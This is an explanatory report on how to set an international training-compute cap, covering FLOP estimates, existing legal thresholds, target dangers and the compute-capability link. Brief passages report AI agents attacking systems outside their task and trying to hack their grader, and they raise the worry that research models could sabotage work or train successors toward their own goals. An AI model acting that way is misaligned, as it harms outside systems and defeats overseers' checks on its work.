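# Setting the level of an international training-compute cap

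## What a training-compute cap limits, and the scale of today's numbers

A training-compute cap prohibits training any AI model with more than a stated total of arithmetic operations. It appears in several proposals for an international agreement to halt or limit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its appeal is largely practical, because training a leading model has so far taken thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and governments can find and count chips more easily than they can police ideas. Proponents disagree on the number. Published caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so the loosest would permit a training run a thousand times larger than the strictest. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly twenty times as many operations as the lowest cap allows and a fiftieth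 of what the highest allows.

The 10^24 figure comes from an illustrative treaty drafted by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI calls these numbers its current best guess and would let the treaty's parties change them. How strict the limits are depends on what counts as training compute and how much of it developers now use.

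### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition, on numbers with a fractional part. A cap limits the total number of operations used in training, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow cluster of chips will reach the cap if it runs for long enough, just as a fast one will.

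Most of a training run's operations go into adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge and varied body of text. In post-training, they refine it on narrower data, reinforce good answers and add skills such as the use of software tools. Once people are using the model, each answer takes further computation, called inference, which a training-compute cap does not limit. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular system answers hundreds of millions of people, and over time its inference can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

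Pre-training has a standard estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter ought to change, and that takes about twice as many, so four more. The formula leaves out some smaller items, but for large language models it comes close.

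DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published both numbers. The model activates about 37 billion parameters for each token, and it saw 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was about three times a cap of 10^24 and well below a cap of 10^25. This estimate counts only the parameters that V3 activates for each token, which are a small part of its 671 billion. An inspector who put the full count into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high, so a treaty would have to specify which parameters count.

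A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed they actually reach. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of clusters of 16 H100s, and MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That assumes the chips run at peak speed the whole time. At 40% of peak, which is closer to ordinary practice, it would take five years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the parameter method and the hardware method as one possible check on what a developer declares.

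There is no agreed standard for which computation belongs in the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of artificial training data. The difference between the two counts can be large. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, though the whole effort behind GPT-5, including experiments, probably used more. The wider count looks safer for a cap, because a cap on pre-training alone would encourage developers to move the work into post-training. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which is to count by default all computation that directly contributes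 to the released model's parameters and to write down the exceptions.

### From 10^22 to the largest known run

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, whose *Data on AI Models* covers more than 3,000 systems. The cost estimates are rougher. MIRI puts a training run of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars. Epoch AI puts one of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions and the most advanced models of 2025 at hundreds of millions. The other costs in the table scale MIRI's figure in proportion to compute, and none of them includes salaries or failed experiments.

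| Level (FLOP) | Model near it | Estimated training compute | Basis | Rough cost of a run at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | GPT-3, 13-billion-parameter version (2020) | 2 × 10^22 | Published parameters and tokens | $10,000 |
| 10^23 | GPT-3, full version (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Published parameters and tokens | $100,000 |
| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, which treats the figure as known | $1 million |
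| 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time; low precision | Tens of millions |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Hundreds of millions |
| 10^27 | Claude Mythos (2026) | 10^27 | One researcher's guess | $1 billion |

The estimates in the lower half of this ladder are fairly solid, but those in the upper half are not, because the leading companies stopped publishing the inputs. What they still disclose tends to be indirect. After Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Mollick added this to the article in a note, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Epoch AI used remarks of this kind to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for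 the model, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10^25.

When a company discloses nothing useful about a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. To test this method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for several known models and estimated them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, so a model exactly at MIRI's limit appeared to have used 4.6 times that limit. The method also fails for reasoning models, which use extra computation to reason before they answer, and Epoch AI gives no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

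Public estimates of training compute can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's loosest confidence label, "speculative", allows an error of a factor of 30 in either direction. That 900-fold range is almost as wide as the gap between the strictest and loosest caps. Developers know their own totals, and treaty inspectors with access to training records and data centres would have much better numbers than the public has. Public debate about where to set the cap, however, has to rely on rough estimates.

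Estimates are least reliable for the largest training runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept to that pace after Grok 4, they passed 10^27 around the end of 2025 and now stand at more than 4 × 10^27. Grok 4 may well have been ahead of the trend, in which case the true figure is lower.

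Enough chips exist for such a run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, it would perform about 4.7 × 10^27 operations. It is not publicly known whether any single run has used that much. The closest thing to a public figure for 2026 is speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 10^27 based on the company's total compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's abilities, quotes his guess and notes that it roughly matches the long-run trend, but reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models. A cap at 10^27 would therefore be twice the size of the largest known run, but a run whose size is undisclosed may already have exceeded it.

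Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how much computation the largest site of December 2025 could do in a month. At that rate, counting only raw arithmetic, the whole site would take less than two hours to perform 10^24 operations, the bottom of the disputed range.

### Thresholds already in law

Two compute numbers now have legal force, and both lie inside the disputed range. Neither of them forbids anyone to train anything.

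The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so might pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that fulfils them may train as large a model as it can afford. The Act also provides for updating the threshold as the technology changes.

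California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since the start of 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, including compute used for fine-tuning. The largest developers above this threshold must publish their safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Two earlier American attempts failed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold anywhere, which also triggered reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

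Both surviving laws have been under some pressure. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of its numbers pointed to the EU's effort to simplify its digital rules and to a Trump executive order that weakens SB 53. The reader suspected that political feasibility had set these levels, with safety analysis playing little part, and warned that officials might therefore find 10^24 outlandish. That is one person's reading of the politics, but MIRI's prohibition would start at a tenth of the threshold for European duties and a hundredth of California's.

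The gap makes more sense if we distinguish reporting thresholds from caps. Above a reporting threshold, a developer must notify, test or obtain approval, but may still train. A cap prohibits training above its level. Under a reporting threshold, someone then examines the actual model, so the developer of a harmless model faces only some paperwork and testing. Under a cap, nobody ever trains that model, and its benefits are lost along with its risks. If the level is too high, the results are similar, since a reporting threshold lets a dangerous model escape scrutiny and a cap lets someone build it. MIRI's draft uses both, with monitoring from 10^22 and prohibition from 10^24.

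### Why limit an input

Negotiators care about training compute only as a sign of what a model can do. MIRI thinks it would be ideal to prohibit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can test a model for an ability before the model exists. By the time a test comes back positive, the developer has already built what the treaty was supposed to prevent, and it may be impossible to contain. Training compute can be known in advance, because a developer planning a large run has to reserve the chips, settle the size of the model and the amount of data, and find the money before training starts. An inspector can calculate the compute from the same plans.

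Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure, and that companies renting out computing power may be able to confirm how much a customer used without seeing any trade secrets. They also point out that compute tracks cost, so a rule based on it falls on the richest developers and spares universities and small firms. This last advantage weakens as the cap drops. It holds well enough at 10^25, but a run at 10^24 costs a million dollars, which a great many organisations can afford.

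Training compute is only a proxy for danger. Better methods and data keep lowering the amount of compute that a given ability requires, and the link between compute and ability has loosened in other ways too. One commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that superintelligence needs only 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, no cap could help, because nobody can monitor every chip in the world for a day's work. This is a reason to have other safeguards as well, but not a reason to prefer a cap of 10^27 to one of 10^24.

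A less dramatic problem is that much of the literature supporting compute thresholds supports them as filters. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and never as an end in itself. Erben and colleagues would use one to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time. They advise against using it to track a particular level of capability over the years, because improving methods make that increasingly hard. A fixed cap has to be used in this way, since it relies on one number continuing to match one level of danger. MIRI tries to preserve that match by restricting research as well, and its draft would limit monitored runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. MIRI says the world would still be gambling that 10^24 operations with the methods of that date are too few to produce a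 superintelligence.

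## Deciding which danger the cap should prevent

MIRI is betting that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent superintelligence. A government that worries more about engineered pandemics or unemployment may need a different number, because the abilities behind these dangers emerge at different points in AI development, and some already have.

A cap at or above the frontier (the largest runs and most capable models of the day) cannot prevent an ability that frontier models already have. Suppose a developer has used 10^26 operations to train a model that can break into hospital networks. A cap of 10^26 or 10^27 would let anyone with enough money train another one. A lower cap would stop that, but the first model would still exist, because a cap affects only models that nobody has trained yet.

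*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts compute thresholds in a similar way. Models above the frontier would have new abilities that are hard to predict, and models at the frontier may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden harmless work. In March 2025 the paper put the frontier at 10^25. The largest known training run now uses fifty times as much compute.

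### Superintelligence that escapes control

MIRI's cap is part of a wider agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The risks the paper describes include human extinction caused by a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend.

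Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a similar aim. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He was replying to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Amodei also believes that companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough.

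No current model is superintelligent, meaning better than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a cap could in principle still prevent superintelligence. The cap could be set at any level below the danger point (the unknown amount of training compute at which the dangerous ability first appears), possibly even above today's largest runs. Choosing superintelligence as the target therefore leaves more room for disagreement about the level than any other choice does. Someone who thinks the danger point is far away can accept 10^27, while someone who thinks it may be close will want a much lower cap.

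However, a model might escape control well before it is superintelligent. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If negotiators want to prevent that kind of escape too, they should assume the danger point is close to the frontier, which makes a cap that leaves room for growth hard to defend.

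### Automated AI research

Many 2026 proposals aim at an earlier stage, automated AI research, in which AI does the work of AI researchers well enough to speed up its own improvement. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace "automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) then set out several possible rules. One would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

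One reason for this focus is timing. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He fears that the process could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. The AI Futures Project adds that models doing AI research might sabotage it, or train the next model to serve their own goals. It also argues that people who doubt that AI progress will become explosive may be willing to accept its rule about older models, because the rule has little downside if AI speeds up research only a little.

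OpenAI, by contrast, is trying to build a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI argues that a full automated researcher could also do safety research and help build defences against dangerous AI, though it does not conclude that rapid self-improvement is necessarily desirable.

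The most direct evidence on how close this ability is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the remaining speed-up. METR's range is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

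If the estimate is right, individual researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, so if the runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls her own figure very uncertain.

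Tests on separate research tasks give a more mixed picture. METR's original tests measured the length of task that leading models could complete, based on how long the task took people. That length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a single-task pilot also by METR, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

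Results are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models were nevertheless rated "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's internal figures, the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that benchmark trends overstate by a factor of 33 the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real work.

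These findings are compatible, because AI can double the pace of a laboratory while people still choose the experiments and judge the results. That acceleration has already happened, and a cap at or above the frontier would not reverse it. Such a cap might still prevent full automation, if that requires larger models than the cap allows.

A cap does not limit what people do with the models they already have. Lifland estimates that delaying a company's pre-training run by six weeks while its research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. He estimates that a 14-day wait before using each new model for research, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates do not measure the effect of a permanent cap, which is much stricter than a six-week delay, but they suggest that negotiators who fear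 automated research need rules on the use of models as well as a cap.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that wide access to automated researchers would also make the draft agreement's restrictions on research harder to verify. Serious AI research now needs skilled people, who have employers and colleagues and can report violations. A few copies of a capable model could do similar work on a modest number of chips, with no human team to notice and report it. Each discovery would then lower the compute needed to reach the danger point, while the treaty's cap stayed the same. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence therefore also has to stop automated research from spreading.

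### Biological and chemical weapons

Scher and colleagues also list misuse by malicious actors among the dangers that justify their agreement. For weapons, the evidence depends on how much help counts as dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes two levels: a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose skill is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

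Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, places the model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, though the company acknowledges some uncertainty. In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the trial results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a difficult scientific problem. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

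Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but complains that nobody has said what result would have changed it. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updates to the company's thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. A treaty would need its own definitions; otherwise, a company's revision could change what the cap is supposed to prevent.

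By Anthropic's assessment, a cap at the frontier would come too late to prevent models from helping with known weapons, but it might still prevent help with new ones. The cap would have to be much lower to stop more models from reaching CB-1. AI companies were already saying in 2025 that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help, so a cap near the size of that year's largest training runs would let other developers train similar models.

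Safeguards are the main alternative to a low cap. Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a model for weapons depends on the protections its developer adds, and Anthropic restricts the more permissive Mythos version to organisations it has vetted. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. But the company can monitor and block users only while it runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, others can run the model without those checks. The case for a low cap to prevent weapons misuse is therefore stronger if many developers release open weights.

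A general cap is also poorly suited to small models built for biology. Some of these learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A specialised model can be useful with much less compute than a chatbot, since it does not also have to learn languages, history and programming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how AI-assisted design could help people modify a pathogen's traits or its interaction with the immune system.

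President Biden's order of October 2023 allowed for this. Its reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Even the strictest general cap, 10^24, would permit a biology model trained with ten times the compute of the order's reporting threshold. Many university laboratories could afford a run of 10^23 operations.

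Lowering the general cap to 10^23 would forbid a great deal of harmless AI to catch a few specialised models. A separate biology threshold is more sensible, and it could require notice and review without a ban, as the American order did. MIRI's draft would partly do this, because developers would need advance approval for runs in its monitored range. The draft also invites exemptions for medical technology, which negotiators would need to write carefully, since a model that helps to design a vaccine may also help to design a pathogen.

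### Cyberattack

Of these dangers, cyberattack is the one AI models are most clearly capable of already. When Anthropic launched its June models, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use Fable 5's cyber abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. By September the company described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber work. Amodei cites AI-driven cyberattacks as a reason to slow development.

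Developers who publish their models' weights face the same problem. The Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's hacking abilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights and claims that the model rivals the top American ones at coding. The cut may not remove the danger, because finding a flaw in software depends largely on understanding code.

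According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is the existing Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, and its score on an in-house test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. Moonshot did not need a new pre-training run, so a cap on pre-training alone would not have prevented the improvement. A cap on all training might have prevented it, depending on the level, but a cap cannot undo the release of the weights, which are now public.

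A cap could still slow the growth of these abilities and give defenders time to repair their systems. But a low cap would also deny defenders better tools, while attackers kept the open models they already had. Anthropic, for example, gives selected security teams access to Mythos so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important software. Cyberattack alone is therefore a weak reason for a very low cap. Controlling access and repairing software faster would address the danger from existing models more directly.

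### Any advance beyond today's models

The cap could also be meant to ensure that nobody ever trains a model more capable than those that existed before the agreement. MIRI gives the example of someone concerned about job losses, for whom even a marginal improvement could have a big effect. MIRI distinguishes this from its own aim of ensuring that nobody ever trains a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous AI.

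For now, the two aims support similar caps. MIRI hopes that unacceptable danger begins above today's best models but does not know how far above, so it recommends keeping new models below the frontier as a precaution. As evidence came in, the aims would support different caps. Suppose that, ten years into an agreement, researchers established that models trained with 10^26 operations were safe. MIRI's reasoning would then favour a higher cap, because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase catastrophic risk. A party that had signed to protect jobs would have no reason to agree. If negotiators do not address this disagreement in the text, it may come up again at the first review.

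A freeze is also the hardest aim to achieve with a fixed cap. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run at 10^26 would match one of today's 10^27 models in about two years, and a run at 10^24 would match it in a little over six years. MIRI thinks the recent trend is even faster. To freeze the frontier, a treaty would have to stop improvements in methods or keep lowering the cap.

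Even a perfect freeze on training might not protect jobs. Employers are still learning to use the models they have, and could keep replacing workers with them for years. A government whose main concern is employment would need to regulate how firms use AI, or help the people affected.

### From the danger to the number

Except for the biology figure, which comes from the 2023 order, the ranges below are rough inferences from this evidence, based on a current frontier of about 10^27 operations. Each range applies only to new training.

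| Danger | Evidence from current models | Implied level (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence that escapes control | No model has reached it; less capable agents have already attacked systems outside their task | Anywhere below an unknown danger point; proposals run from 10^24 to 10^27 |
| Automated AI research | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, but people still direct the work | 10^27 or lower to prevent full automation, with limits on using existing models for research |
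| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Present, in Anthropic's judgement | Well below the frontier, perhaps 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Help with new biological or chemical weapons | Not yet present, in Anthropic's judgement, though expert teams already gain time | No higher than about 10^27 |
| Misuse of specialised biology models | AI-assisted design could help people modify pathogens | A separate threshold near 10^23 |
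| Cyberattack | Present, in Anthropic's judgement; Moonshot chose to curb it in an open-weight model | Well below the frontier, perhaps 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Any advance beyond today's models | Any improvement counts | 10^24 or lower, falling further if methods keep improving |

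## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

All of these ranges assume that a given amount of training compute brings a given degree of danger. That assumption depends on more compute lowering a model's prediction error, lower error raising its test scores, and models with higher scores being able to do more harm. Researchers have measured in great detail how compute affects error, but hardly anyone has measured how test scores relate to harm.

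### Compute and prediction error

During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every word of a text. The rest shrinks as compute grows, along a curve so regular that researchers call it a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the unavoidable part of the loss. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results of training runs, and a larger α means loss falls faster as compute increases.

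DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study put α at about 0.154. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the avoidable loss at that value takes about 90 times as much compute. A run at 10^27 FLOP would have about a third of the avoidable loss of a run at 10^24. But α varies with the training text and how developers split it into tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 in their own small experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At that value, halving the avoidable loss would take about 1,700 times as much compute.

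This is still the most reliable of the three relationships for a developer who keeps the same methods, because a series of small runs roughly predicts the result of a large one. But extrapolation can still go wrong. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law put the amount of training data for large models too low, partly because its experiments were small, and the Chinchilla study later corrected it.

### Prediction error and test scores

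A low loss does not show whether a model can find flaws in software. For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Fogelson and colleagues derive a simple link between the two. Suppose that an answer takes T tokens and the model must get every one of them right. Its chance of getting a single token right is about e^(−L), where L now means only the avoidable loss, so its chance of getting the whole answer right is:

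accuracy = e^(−L × T)

This gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute: scores stay near zero, climb, then level off near 100%. With α at 0.154, a test on which a 10^24 model scores 10% would give about 20% at 10^25, 32% at 10^26 and 45% at 10^27. Scores on a test that needs longer answers would start to climb at a higher level of compute. The derivation is crude because real models can recover from a wrong word, but benchmark scores do tend to follow curves of this shape, with no clear point at which an ability begins.

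Actual scores scatter widely around the curve. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores can be forecast. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted a forecast to the oldest group, checked it against the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the test. Some forecasts used only pre-training compute, and others only the release date. The researchers either predicted the benchmark score directly or first predicted a general measure of ability, either a composite of benchmark scores or a rating based on users' votes.

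| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error from compute (percentage points) | Typical error from release date (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through a composite of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through users' votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |

These errors are for the best models of their time. Release date was the better predictor in two of the three comparisons, probably because it reflects both growth in compute and improvements in methods. A cap would break the historical link between date and compute, so negotiators could not simply use dates instead. The test also included few frontier models and did not count computation after pre-training.

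A larger study suggests that compute predicts the performance of the best models better than that of ordinary ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. If scores on other benchmarks rise similarly with compute, a forecasting error of 12 points near the middle of the scale corresponds to about a fourfold difference in compute.

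Compute accounted for only 32% of the variation across all 809 models, but for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The frontier figure may be too high because it relies on an estimate that the best model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate implies about 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run. With a lower estimate for GPT-4.5, compute would probably account for less of the performance at the frontier.

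Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That gap is larger than the tenfold difference between a cap of 10^24 and a cap of 10^25. Because a cap has to contain the most efficient model anyone can train under it, these outliers matter more to negotiators than the average.

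Single benchmarks are also a poor guide over long periods, because models soon reach the top of the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, fitted to best reproduce 1,324 results from 179 models. The fit used no compute data, yet ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope is uncertain. Among three generations of Meta's Llama models, the steepest slope was about 1.7 times the shallowest.

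Much besides training compute now affects capability. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Scores for the newest models are hard to compare with training compute because few of their totals are public. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out OpenAI's o1 for this reason. The relationship between compute and capability is therefore best documented for models well below the frontier.

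### Test scores and harm

Benchmark scores give some indication of how well models do longer practical work. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR. But METR's tasks are also tests, and results outside them can be disappointing. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on work from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

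A general index can also miss a specialised danger, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at biology or hacking. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, where 1 would be perfect, but the lowest was 0.46. The median overstates how closely the benchmarks track the index, because the index is built from those same benchmarks.

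Harm depends on people as well as models. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This shows that a big advance in ability need not lead to a visible rise in harm straight away. It does not show that the model's hacking abilities are harmless, because Anthropic restricts their use, three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

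Fogelson and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it can do more damage each time. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent and each incident four times as harmful, the expected harm doubles even though the safety score improves. Nobody has a curve that relates training compute to expected damage, so the danger point that a cap must stay below can only be a matter of judgement.

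### Better methods and effective compute

The argument so far has assumed that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training compute, but a rough calculation suggests that compute cannot fully explain them. If a model must get every step of a long task right, halving its error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete. If error rates per step fell only as fast as avoidable loss did in the Chinchilla study, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would lengthen tasks by less than 30% a year. METR measured task lengths doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Either errors on tasks fall much faster than loss, or most of the gain came from something other than compute.

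Better methods and data are the obvious candidates. Researchers often describe their contribution in terms of effective compute:

effective compute = C × g^t

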